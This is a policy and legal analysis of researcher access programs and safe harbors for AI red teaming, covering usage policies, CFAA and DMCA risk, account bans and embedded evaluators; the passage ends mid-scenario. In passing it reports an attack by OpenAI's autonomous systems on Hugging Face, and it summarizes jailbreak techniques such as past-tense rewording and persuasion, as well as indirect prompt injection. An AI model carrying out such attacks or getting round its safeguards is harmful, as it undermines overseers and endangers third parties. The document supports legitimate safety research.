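# Researcher access programs as partial safe harbors for AI red teaming

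## Why testing an AI model can break its developer's rules

Researcher access programs give approved outsiders credits to use an AI developer's models, early or less restricted versions of those models, or both, so that they can study them. Much of their work is red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. Red teaming often breaks the rules that a developer sets for all its users, and an access program may not be a safe harbor, which is a promise or a law that shields people from punishment as long as they keep to stated conditions. A developer can pay for someone's tests without permitting every test that the person wants to run, or permit the tests without promising anything about what happens to the tester afterwards.

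A developer's rules are in two documents. The usage policy lists what people may and may not do with a model, and it usually forbids more than the law does. The terms of service are the contract that every user accepts, and they make the usage policy binding. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that a breach of the policy is therefore a breach of the contract. The company can respond by closing the account or suing. Testing can require such a breach, because a researcher who wants to know whether clever prompting can get a chatbot to write instructions for a weapon can only find out by asking for them, which the policy forbids.

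Outsiders have found that safeguards can fail in less widely spoken languages, that persistent persuasion can overcome a model's refusals, and that customers can remove a model's safety training with the developer's own customization tools. Longpre and colleagues list such work and note that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibit many of the methods it used. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) noted that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (get round their refusals with a crafted prompt) even to assess threats to US national security. Some rules have since tightened. In December, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the social network X was rewriting its terms to penalize jailbreaking, just as Reddit closed a jailbreaking forum with more than 229,000 members.

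A red teamer differs from an attacker in purpose and care, which are hard to judge from a log of prompts. Longpre and colleagues, adapting a US Justice Department definition, describe good-faith research as testing that aims to find or fix flaws, is designed to avoid harm, and produces results used mainly for safety or security. Companies often use a vulnerability disclosure policy to tell such researchers what they may test and how and when to report what they find. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's policy asks testers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists and to coordinate the timing of publication. But a 2024 review by Longpre and colleagues found that most of the protections attached to such policies covered only traditional security flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts,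 and left out jailbreaks.

### Suspension, lawsuit, prosecution

Developers can respond to a suspected violation with anything from a warning or a blocked request to a lawsuit. Suspending an account is the easiest serious step because the developer needs nobody else's agreement. Anthropic's grounds for a ban include repeated usage policy violations and breaches of its terms. A ban can disrupt far more than one study, since a researcher may need the same account for all their other work on the model. Banned users can appeal, but the odds look poor. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic counted about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3%. Those figures cover every kind of user, so they don't measure how often Anthropic bans researchers by mistake.

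A civil suit is the second risk. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that developers had suspended accounts but that none had yet sought money or an injunction to enforce its terms. They doubt that such a claim would succeed, because damages would be hard to establish and federal copyright law may displace a contract claim that amounts to private ownership of text nobody owns. They are most doubtful about clauses that stop customers from building competing models. They think courts are more likely to enforce "responsible use" rules, which are the ones a red teamer breaks. Even if a company would probably lose, a letter from its lawyers may still worry a graduate student.

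A company cannot promise immunity from criminal prosecution, because the state decides whether to prosecute. Longpre and colleagues warn that some outputs, especially images, are illegal to produce in certain jurisdictions whatever the purpose. The other concern in the United States comes from two federal statutes, both of which also allow private companies to sue.

### Does a prompt count as hacking?

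The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorization or to "exceed authorized access". For years, many courts applied the second phrase to anyone who used a website in a way its owner had forbidden. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person with lawful access exceeds it only by entering a part of the system that is closed to them. Breaking a usage policy is therefore not enough in itself. The Court compared access limits to gates that are either up or down, and it is still unsettled whether a model's trained refusal counts as a gate.

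*When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that a user commits a crime by deliberately getting past a restriction the developer built into an AI model and obtaining information as a result. Both acts are elements of the offense. The paper compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that makes a database return restricted records. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) develops the argument more fully and reaches the same conclusion, but argues that prosecutors should pursue only a limited set of harmful cases.

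Henderson and Lemley think it is a stretch to call this hacking, because the user has not spoofed a password or bypassed any real code restriction, only phrased a question in a way that the model will answer. Kilovaty acknowledges part of this problem, citing the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view that code has to be a "real barrier" rather than a "speed bump" before bypassing it becomes a crime. The evidence on jailbreaks makes Kilovaty's position harder to defend, because users can get past some refusals by putting the request in the past tense, which looks a lot like a speed bump. The database comparison works best where a prompt extracts something stored and secret, such as a company's confidential code, and less well for text that the model composes on the spot, though Kilovaty thinks this makes little difference.

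Henderson and Lemley seem to have the better argument about ordinary jailbreaks from a researcher's own account, but the law is not settled. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar addressed the question in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, responding to Longpre and colleagues, and Henderson and Lemley count them among those who think the Act might apply in some situations. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls the Act's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question". It also cites earlier legal guidance that researchers do not violate the Act if they work with public resources or with valid credentials issued to them. But a suspended researcher no longer has valid credentials, so opening a second account to finish the study may be riskier than the jailbreak that led to the suspension.

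Other kinds of test fit the statute even less neatly. In indirect prompt injection, the tester hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will later read, so the tester never personally gets past an access barrier. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* examines this mismatch. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that a user who sends Perplexity's AI agent to Amazon's site is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The case did not involve jailbreaks, but on the same reasoning, researchers who set an agent to probe someone else's service would probably be responsible for the access themselves.

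The other statute is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. To use it against a jailbreak, a developer would need to show that the jailbreak circumvented such a measure and that the measure protected a copyrighted work. Henderson and Lemley note that model outputs currently get no copyright protection. A developer could argue instead that its model has memorized copyrighted books and that its refusals control access to them, but that admission would hurt it badly in authors' and publishers' lawsuits against AI companies. In 2024, the US Copyright Office took the view that bypassing a model's guardrails is not circumvention, so it saw no need for the research exemption that petitioners had requested.

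A December 2025 ruling in the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI supports the same conclusion. In the passage that Barry Sookman (2025) reproduces, the court compared robots.txt, a file that asks automated crawlers to stay away from parts of a website, to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to the lawn. A model's refusal does more than a sign because it withholds the answer, at least briefly, but a refusal that a user can get past by rewording a sentence is a weak access control. OpenAI benefited from the court's narrow reading of access control, so it would be poorly placed to argue for a broad one against a researcher.

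The closest thing to a test case involved business rivals. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued three competitors in 2025. In its complaint against Pathway Medical, OpenEvidence (2025) described dozens of prompt injections as cyberattacks. Its suit against Doximity invoked both the CFAA and the DMCA and alleged that engineers had posed as doctors to extract proprietary code (*Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*). Pathway (2025) replied that the CFAA does not apply to public websites and that OpenEvidence had not made out a circumvention claim. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit after Doximity bought that company (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025) and settled with the third rival, Veracity Health, within days (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*,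 2025). It settled with Doximity in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). The suits ended without the final judgment some researchers had hoped for on whether a prompt can be hacking.

### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research, and that violating a website's terms of service is not enough on its own for a federal charge. Federal prosecutors must follow this policy and consult the department's computer crime section before bringing a CFAA case.

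The policy offers substantial protection against prosecution but almost none against the other two risks, civil suits and account closure. It is an instruction from the department to its own lawyers about how to use their discretion. It did not amend the Act, which still lets private parties sue, and a judge in a civil case applies the statute rather than the department's priorities. Law firms told their clients so within weeks. An analysis on Mondaq warned researchers not to treat the policy as a concrete assurance, because it has no effect on civil liability, and *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022), from the law firm WSGR, made the same point. The policy also does not stop a company from closing an account. A later administration can rewrite it, as this version replaced one from 2014.

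The policy's wording is also narrower than AI researchers need. It covers work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", and someone who tests whether an image generator produces racist stereotypes is not obviously looking for either. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop in 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI systems but had not yet received it.

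### Does the fear change what people study?

Most of the evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues, who drew it from informal discussions among themselves and with others in the field. In their account, many researchers wait for someone else to go first, then copy what that person did without being penalized. Some pick milder problems than they otherwise would, such as text rather than provocative images. Others share their findings only with close contacts, or publish late, because they have no guidance on whether they may release a working exploit or should warn the company first. Some work shifts to models such as Meta's Llama, which researchers can download and test on their own machines without risking an account, though they would rather test the deployed systems that millions of people use. In an October 2024 talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that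 researchers without connections at the leading labs also worry about their chances of getting a job there.

The fear has some basis. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how many suspensions there were or what caused them. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who showed with the scientist Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Repeated suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also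 changed its terms to threaten account suspension or legal action over such research, and told users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, it would "come find You". Henderson and Lemley note that Midjourney later removed that passage.

It is harder to say how much research goes undone. Longpre and colleagues call their sample imperfect because it consists of people who chose to do safety research and leaves out those who chose not to, lacked access, or were deterred by fear of liability. The argument is about the people left out, so the sample cannot show how often researchers are deterred, and it may well understate the problem. On the other hand, Longpre and colleagues were arguing for a reform, the legal and technical safe harbors of their title, and they themselves report that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

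The best-documented suspensions of 2026 affected people who use a model as a tool for security work rather than attack the model itself. On October 23 OpenAI deactivated the account of a security researcher known as @log4j for "Cyber Abuse", along with about $500 of credit. The researcher had been using the service to reverse engineer a Samsung television at home, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* summarizes findings by the news site 404 Media, which found other users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had received warnings or lost accounts. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported refusals but no bans.

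An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon said that the blocks were mostly accidental, that Codex had never prohibited reverse engineering, and that the problem was a boundary that is hard to draw. That boundary must be even harder to draw for red teamers, whose prompts are supposed to look like an attacker's. When @log4j got the account back after 11 days, OpenAI apologized for the mistake by email but did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

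## What researcher access programs grant and what they withhold

The researcher known as @log4j was an ordinary customer, but most access programs apply the same usage policy and enforcement to people the developer has vetted and funded. The main exceptions are arrangements that a developer negotiates with a few chosen testers, and those usually limit what the testers may publish. The table compares the programs on five questions.

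| Program | Pays for use? | Opens models or behavior closed to others? | Permits what the usage policy forbids? | Stops enforcement? | Free to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits | No | No | No, ordinary appeal | Under OpenAI's publication policy |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Free credits | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
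| Anthropic AI for Science | Free credits | No | No | No | Unclear |
| OpenAI early access (applications closed January 2025) | Not stated | Unreleased models | Invited risky demonstrations, no written exemption | No, access could end without notice | Not stated |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber | Separate grants | More permissive models, by invitation | No | No | Not stated |
| OpenAI life sciences access | No | Less restricted models | No | No, close monitoring | Not stated |
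| OpenAI biology bug bounty | Prizes | No | Yes, for the set challenge | Implied for that challenge | No, nondisclosure agreement |
| OpenAI contracts with outside testers (2025) | Payment offered | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | Yes, for agreed tests | Not stated | Only with written approval |
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator, at Anthropic (2026) | Equipment and workspace | Internal tools and information | By agreement | Not stated | Yes, after redactions |
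| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, at OpenAI (2026) | Computing costs, no fee | Internal models and evaluations | By agreement | Disputes can go to a board committee | Yes, after redactions, on released models only |

### Credits on the usual terms

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program helps pay for tests but doesn't give researchers permission to run them. It offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which are prepaid use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface. The credits last 12 months and work on any publicly available model. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits applications to nonprofits that do research and people actively affiliated with a university or other research organization, which rules out freelancers and hobbyists. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter, and successful applicants get credits about four to six weeks later. Someone who applies just after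 a review could wait four months, a long time for anyone who wants to test a newly released model.

Longpre and colleagues criticized access programs in 2024 for inadequate funding. The $1,000 that OpenAI's program grants is still small compared with the company's Codex fund awards of up to $25,000 per open source project.

The program's research interests include how people could misuse systems like the API and what "red teaming" approaches might help developers release such technology responsibly. On the same page, OpenAI tells researchers that they are "still bound to our Usage Policies". A researcher could therefore receive credits for a proposal to study how people get weapons advice out of an OpenAI model, then lose their account for carrying out the study.

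Researchers who receive a warning or a suspension can appeal through OpenAI's help center if they believe it "was done in error". That option is much less useful to a red teamer who did ask for forbidden material than to someone whose harmless prompts set off a filter, because the red teamer's suspension was not an error under the policy. The OpenAI FAQ gives the same answer to people who think their research got them banned. According to its entry on changing universities, OpenAI cannot move awarded credits to a new account, so a banned researcher would probably lose the rest of the grant as well.

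Anthropic's program began as early access to Claude and is now mainly a subsidy for using models that anyone can buy. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company has given selected safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it was on sale. By 2024, applicants emailed Anthropic their role, their past work and two or three sentences about their plans, and Anthropic promised in *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes* to respond within a few business days. The current External Researcher Access Program gives free API credits for research on AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Anthropic calls it a high-volume program and does not offer nonpublic or experimental models through it.

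Anthropic's clearest statement on exemptions concerns a separate program, AI for Science, which gives credits to academic and nonprofit scientists. Anthropic tells those applicants that they "do not receive exemption from our Usage Policy" and that its enforcement team will act whenever an organization's prompts reach its violation rate thresholds. A red teamer is more likely than a chemist to reach such a threshold, and could do so on the first day. It is less clear whether the safety program offers exemptions, so anyone who plans to jailbreak Claude with its credits should get written permission first.

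### How well developers explain the programs

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. The average score was about 41. Longpre and Kapoor, listed first and second on the 2024 safe harbor paper, also worked on the index, so the paper and the index are not fully independent criticisms of the industry.

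Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores OpenAI on whether it discloses how it grants API credits to outsiders. To earn the point, a company has to say where to apply, give explicit selection criteria, and commit to a decision within a specified, reasonable time. OpenAI cited its Researcher Access Program and the Codex fund, but it got no point because it had not disclosed its selection criteria or its policy on timing. It also missed the point for specialized access. It had named outside organizations that tested its o3 model early but had not given figures for everyone with such access.

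The index's verdict on credits may be out of date. The program's FAQ now lists the review criteria (the proposal's relevance, its fit with OpenAI's research priorities and the applicant's legitimacy) and gives the four-to-six-week estimate. That is close to the index's own example of a satisfactory answer. But a red teamer would learn very little from the point, because the indicator does not cover what happens to a recipient who breaks the usage policy. A company can even earn the point by disclosing that it grants no credits.

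On September 19, 2026, Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 schemes that give academics access to AI models or computing power. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) analyzes the ten that met her criteria. Nine of the ten stated who was eligible. Six, including Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, did not say how long access lasts. Between five and seven, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, did not say who is liable for how the access is used. Seven did not report whether recipients used what they received.

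The ranges come from disagreement between two separate AI-assisted coding passes over the same documents. Lavinda reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the two passes agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 1 for duration, 0.355 for liability, and 0.275 for whether a recipient could use the award as intended without further action by the university. The finding about duration is therefore solid for these ten programs, but the one about liability depends heavily on how a reader interprets the terms.

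Most of the ten serve general science, such as Anthropic's team plan for scientists and the US government's pilot program for sharing computing resources. Only the two companies' researcher access programs have much to do with red teaming. Lavinda did not record whether any program permits tests that a usage policy forbids. Her main concern is the permission a researcher may need from their own university. She describes one case, in which she was the lead researcher and the university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Eighteen days after she asked about a 25-seat workspace, she had received only an automated ticket. The planned work was ordinary science, and a request to extract dangerous answers from a chatbot would presumably be no easier to approve.

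### Fewer refusals and continued enforcement

Other programs offer access to unreleased models. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. In *Early access for safety testing*, it encouraged them to build controlled demonstrations of how the models could cause significant harm, which comes much closer to permission than anything in the credit programs.

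OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed the company to review prompts and outputs to enforce the terms, and to withdraw access to any feature without notice. The terms also prohibited some kinds of safety research. Participants could not use outputs to train a model, so they could not have trained a jailbreak detector on the answers they collected. They also could not try to extract OpenAI's technology. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. Demonstrating that weakness on an early access model would have broken the terms.

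Trusted access tiers give verified users in a particular field a version of a service that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the need for such a tier with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to attack it. The scheme uses identity and trust to separate the two, and security teams that need still more permissive models can ask to join an invite-only program. OpenAI set aside a further $10 million in API credits for defensive security work. Its life sciences scheme gives selected institutions a model that answers in more detail on topics with both beneficial and harmful uses, though it still blocks help with weapons.

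Users with trusted access get fewer refusals, but they are still bound by the company's usage policy, which it enforces separately from the model's learned refusals, through monitoring and its own staff. OpenAI requires trusted cybersecurity users to follow its usage policies and terms, and still prohibits creating malware and unauthorized testing. In OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the policies "remain in effect in all cases" and the company promises to watch closely for abuse. Users can therefore lose their account over a question the model answered. Trusted access may even make accidental violations easier, because a refusal warns users that they are close to breaking the policy.

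The tiers are also meant for people who use a model to secure software or study proteins, whereas a red teamer often wants to know whether an ordinary customer can get past the ordinary model's safeguards. Testing a permissive model cannot show this because it lacks some of those safeguards, but it can show what a model could do for someone who had already defeated them.

OpenAI's biology bug bounty permits vetted testers to try to break a model's safeguards against dangerous biological questions and offers prizes for success. The permission covers only that challenge. A nondisclosure agreement also keeps testers from publishing what they find, which is a serious drawback for academics, whose careers depend on publishing.

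### Embedded assessors

Professional evaluators have made a similar trade for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with organizations that test models before release. OpenAI gave some of them models without safety mitigations and let others read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. It offered all of them payment that did not depend on the results. In return, they had to submit any publication for OpenAI's written approval. The contracts treated an unreleased model's outputs, and anything a tester discovered by using it, as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators have published reports after such a review. However, a tester who needs written approval cannot promise the public that unfavorable findings will be published.

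The newer arrangements place assessors inside the company and loosen that control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

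Redaction can still remove a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take much of the argument on trust.

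OpenAI's version followed a pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". He made the pledge after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also published principles for assessors that month, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organizations.

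Transluce has published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models and some of the internal tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this access as "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it may not publish results about such models.

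Transluce negotiated some safeguards for its independence. It takes no payment, can report which requests OpenAI declined, and can raise disputes with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. These terms are better than the 2025 requirement of written approval, at least for work on released models.

Critics compared the program with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before its assessors have any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Von Arx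 argued that such conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but agreed that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair, since Transluce describes its own access in much the same way.

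Developers have reasons to limit what outsiders see. Charnock and colleagues note that a leak about a company's safety filters could help attackers, a malicious evaluator could misuse a model with no refusals, and supervising visitors takes staff time. They think companies can manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site document rooms. These are reasons to guard secrets and unreleased models, but they do not explain why a graduate student with $1,000 of credits should risk a ban for testing a model that is already public. A promise not to suspend good-faith testers would reveal nothing confidential, though the developer would still have to tell them apart from attackers.

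## Longpre and colleagues' case for a legal and a technical safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to suspend good-faith testers in March 2024, along with a promise not to sue them. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. The argument has four steps:

1. Outsiders find flaws in AI models that companies miss.
2. Usage policies, backed by account bans and the threat of lawsuits, discourage outsiders from looking.
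3. Researcher access programs do not solve this, because they admit too narrow a group, pay too little and leave the company in charge.
4. Developers should therefore commit to a legal safe harbor, which protects good-faith research from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbor, which protects it from account suspensions.

There is plenty of evidence that outsiders find flaws. Longpre and colleagues add that a company's safety team may be too small and too uniform to anticipate how people around the world will use a model. In the October 2024 talk, Longpre said that developers keep changing models and their safeguards after release, so earlier tests go out of date. The companies may already have known about the flaws that outsiders found and released the models anyway. But the public would have had little way to find out, because no company published reproducible evaluations of its safeguards.

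The evidence that company rules deter research is thinner and comes mostly from informal conversations. Longpre and colleagues also cite the history of social media, where platforms used their terms of service to keep out researchers and journalists, who reported suspensions and legal threats. They think AI developers could do the same more easily, because a leading AI model usually requires an account and only the user sees the answers. Anyone can use a search engine without an account, and many social media posts are public.

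### Seven developers in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. This table follows the descriptions in the paper's appendix.

| Developer | Access for researchers | Legal safe harbor | Explained how it enforced its rules? | Gave reasons for blocking a prompt? | Heard appeals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Access program | Security research, plus some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
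| Anthropic | Limited early access | Security research only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Downloadable models | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Google | None | None | No | Some | No |
| Inflection | None | None | No | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None | None, but allowed adversarial attacks on conditions | No | No | No |

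None of the seven companies clearly protected all good-faith research. OpenAI came closest, having widened its safe harbor after reading a draft of the paper, but Longpre and colleagues found its scope ambiguous. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and received no reply. Cohere let people attack its models if they reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack, but it made no promise about what would happen to them.

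The paper's summary table does not fully match the appendix. For example, it gives Cohere full credit for researcher access and partial credit for a safe harbor, and it counts the three appeals processes as only partial. Some of the comparison is also out of date, since Anthropic now hears appeals. A February 2025 Stanford HAI brief by six of the paper's authors found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection, but it drew on the same review of seven companies.

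### Three complaints about access programs

Longpre and colleagues focus their criticism of access programs on favoritism and unanswered applications. They describe a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helps applicants get in, and warn that people without connections may never hear back. They also suggest that companies may have neglected applications by assigning too few staff to the backlog. They had no figures on who applied and who succeeded, so they could not tell favoritism from neglect. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, add that labs with direct connections to the companies they assess do much of the published research, but they don't give a count.

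The evidence that some programs exclude whole categories of people is now firmer. Lavinda found that five of ten programs admitted only certain types of institution, and her two coding passes gave the same result for every program. This supports the complaint about narrow representation, but it doesn't show that companies favor some eligible people over others.

Longpre and colleagues offer very little evidence on funding. They call it inadequate in the abstract but give no grant sizes, and they describe subsidized credits as a useful first step. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) later provided better evidence in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which examined twelve African AI evaluation projects. All twelve ran on time-limited resources. One benchmark, IrokoBench, used five short-term sources of computing or credits, each requiring a separate application. None of the five benchmarking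 projects documented computing access beyond its current work, so the researchers had no assurance that they could repeat their tests on the next model.

A project's independence may depend less on the size of its grant than on who can withdraw it. Adan and colleagues rated two projects as highly independent, and both had small budgets. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of GPU time for one study, paid for by a foundation grant, and a South African team had no external funding. Projects that relied on credits from AI or cloud companies were rated only partially independent. Adan and colleagues caution that this result follows partly from how they define independence. Most of the projects also measured performance or reviewed other people's evaluations, so their researchers were less likely to be banned than red teamers would be.

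The complaint about dependence on the company rests mainly on incentives. Longpre and colleagues cite research on financial auditing, where letting a company choose its own auditor creates a conflict of interest, and they worry that AI companies will prefer researchers who share their values. They don't document a program rejecting anyone for being critical. Still, a company that selects the testers, pays them and can close their accounts has an obvious way to avoid embarrassment. A safe harbor would remove part of that power. It would not provide any money, but the argument for it doesn't depend on the funding complaint, because a program that paid $100,000 could still ban someone for a jailbreak.

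### What each promise would cover

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research within the rules of its vulnerability disclosure policy. It would treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA and make no circumvention claim under the DMCA. It would waive any of its terms that forbid the research, for that purpose only. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. The promise would cover tests of any system behavior, including behavior the usage policy forbids.

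In return, researchers would test only systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt systems or invade anyone's privacy. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete every copy.

The proposed terms do not require companies to pay researchers' legal costs, although the March abstract might suggest this by describing the safe harbors as "indemnifying" research. *Position*, the conference version that appeared in July (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), changed "indemnifying" to "protecting".

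Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic already offered security researchers some protection but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a person had acted in good faith. A company with that power can withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrass it, so researchers cannot know beforehand whether they will be protected. Under the proposal, published rules would set the standard, and a researcher who was sued could try to show a court that they had followed them.

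The technical safe harbor has weaker wording than the legal one. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers. It could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests, and it would have to reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized. It would also offer independent and timely review of research proposals, and a transparent appeals process. Longpre and colleagues' summary of the paper lists rate limits among the measures that can obstruct research, so slowing an account without closing it could also break the promise.

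Longpre and colleagues would base protection on what people did, judged afterwards, to address the concern that attackers might call themselves researchers to get it. Anyone who used a model's answers to hurt people would lose protection. This idea comes from a Knight First Amendment Institute proposal for research on social media.

The reply works well for lawsuits, because someone planning a fraud is unlikely to worry about a claim for breach of contract. It works less well for suspensions, because closing an account can stop an attack in progress, and a finding of bad faith three weeks later comes too late to do that. Longpre said in the talk that the rules for researchers are verifiable, but a company can fully verify only some of them. It can check that a tester reported a jailbreak on time, but it can't easily find out whether the tester also sold it.

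Companies also have secrets to protect, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a tension between admitting more researchers and ensuring that they all follow the disclosure rules. This tension matters most when researchers try to extract training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes similar legal and technical protections, makes them conditional on researchers not exfiltrating or misusing sensitive information. Companies would need to interpret that condition carefully, because extracting some private data may be the only way to prove that a model leaks it.

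### Review before the research or after a suspension

Longpre and colleagues think the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor is telling researchers from attackers without placing a notable burden on developers. They suggest that companies could hand much of this work to universities, nonprofits or government bodies, which would approve researchers before they start. Each partner organization would get its own API keys, decide who may use them, and take responsibility for any misuse that the company traces to those keys. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. Because companies might choose only friendly partners, Longpre and colleagues want the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, to help select the partners.

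Delegation would save the company staff time, but universities would take on the work and the risk. A university held responsible for misuse may approve only the mildest projects. It may also be slow. Lavinda's university had still not answered her request about an ordinary science workspace when she published.

Companies that don't want to share control over access could instead publish their criteria for admitting researchers and hearing appeals, decide within a set time, and give reasons. Ideally, an independent body would review the decisions. The company would not need a partner to approve researchers in advance, but a suspended researcher would still be without access while waiting for a decision.

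### A flagged account, with and without registration

The paper's appendix outlines a procedure that combines advance registration with a later appeal. Suppose a graduate student tests whether a chatbot will describe self-harm methods to users who present themselves as distressed teenagers. She sends several hundred prompts and gets some dangerous answers, and the company's filter flags her account.

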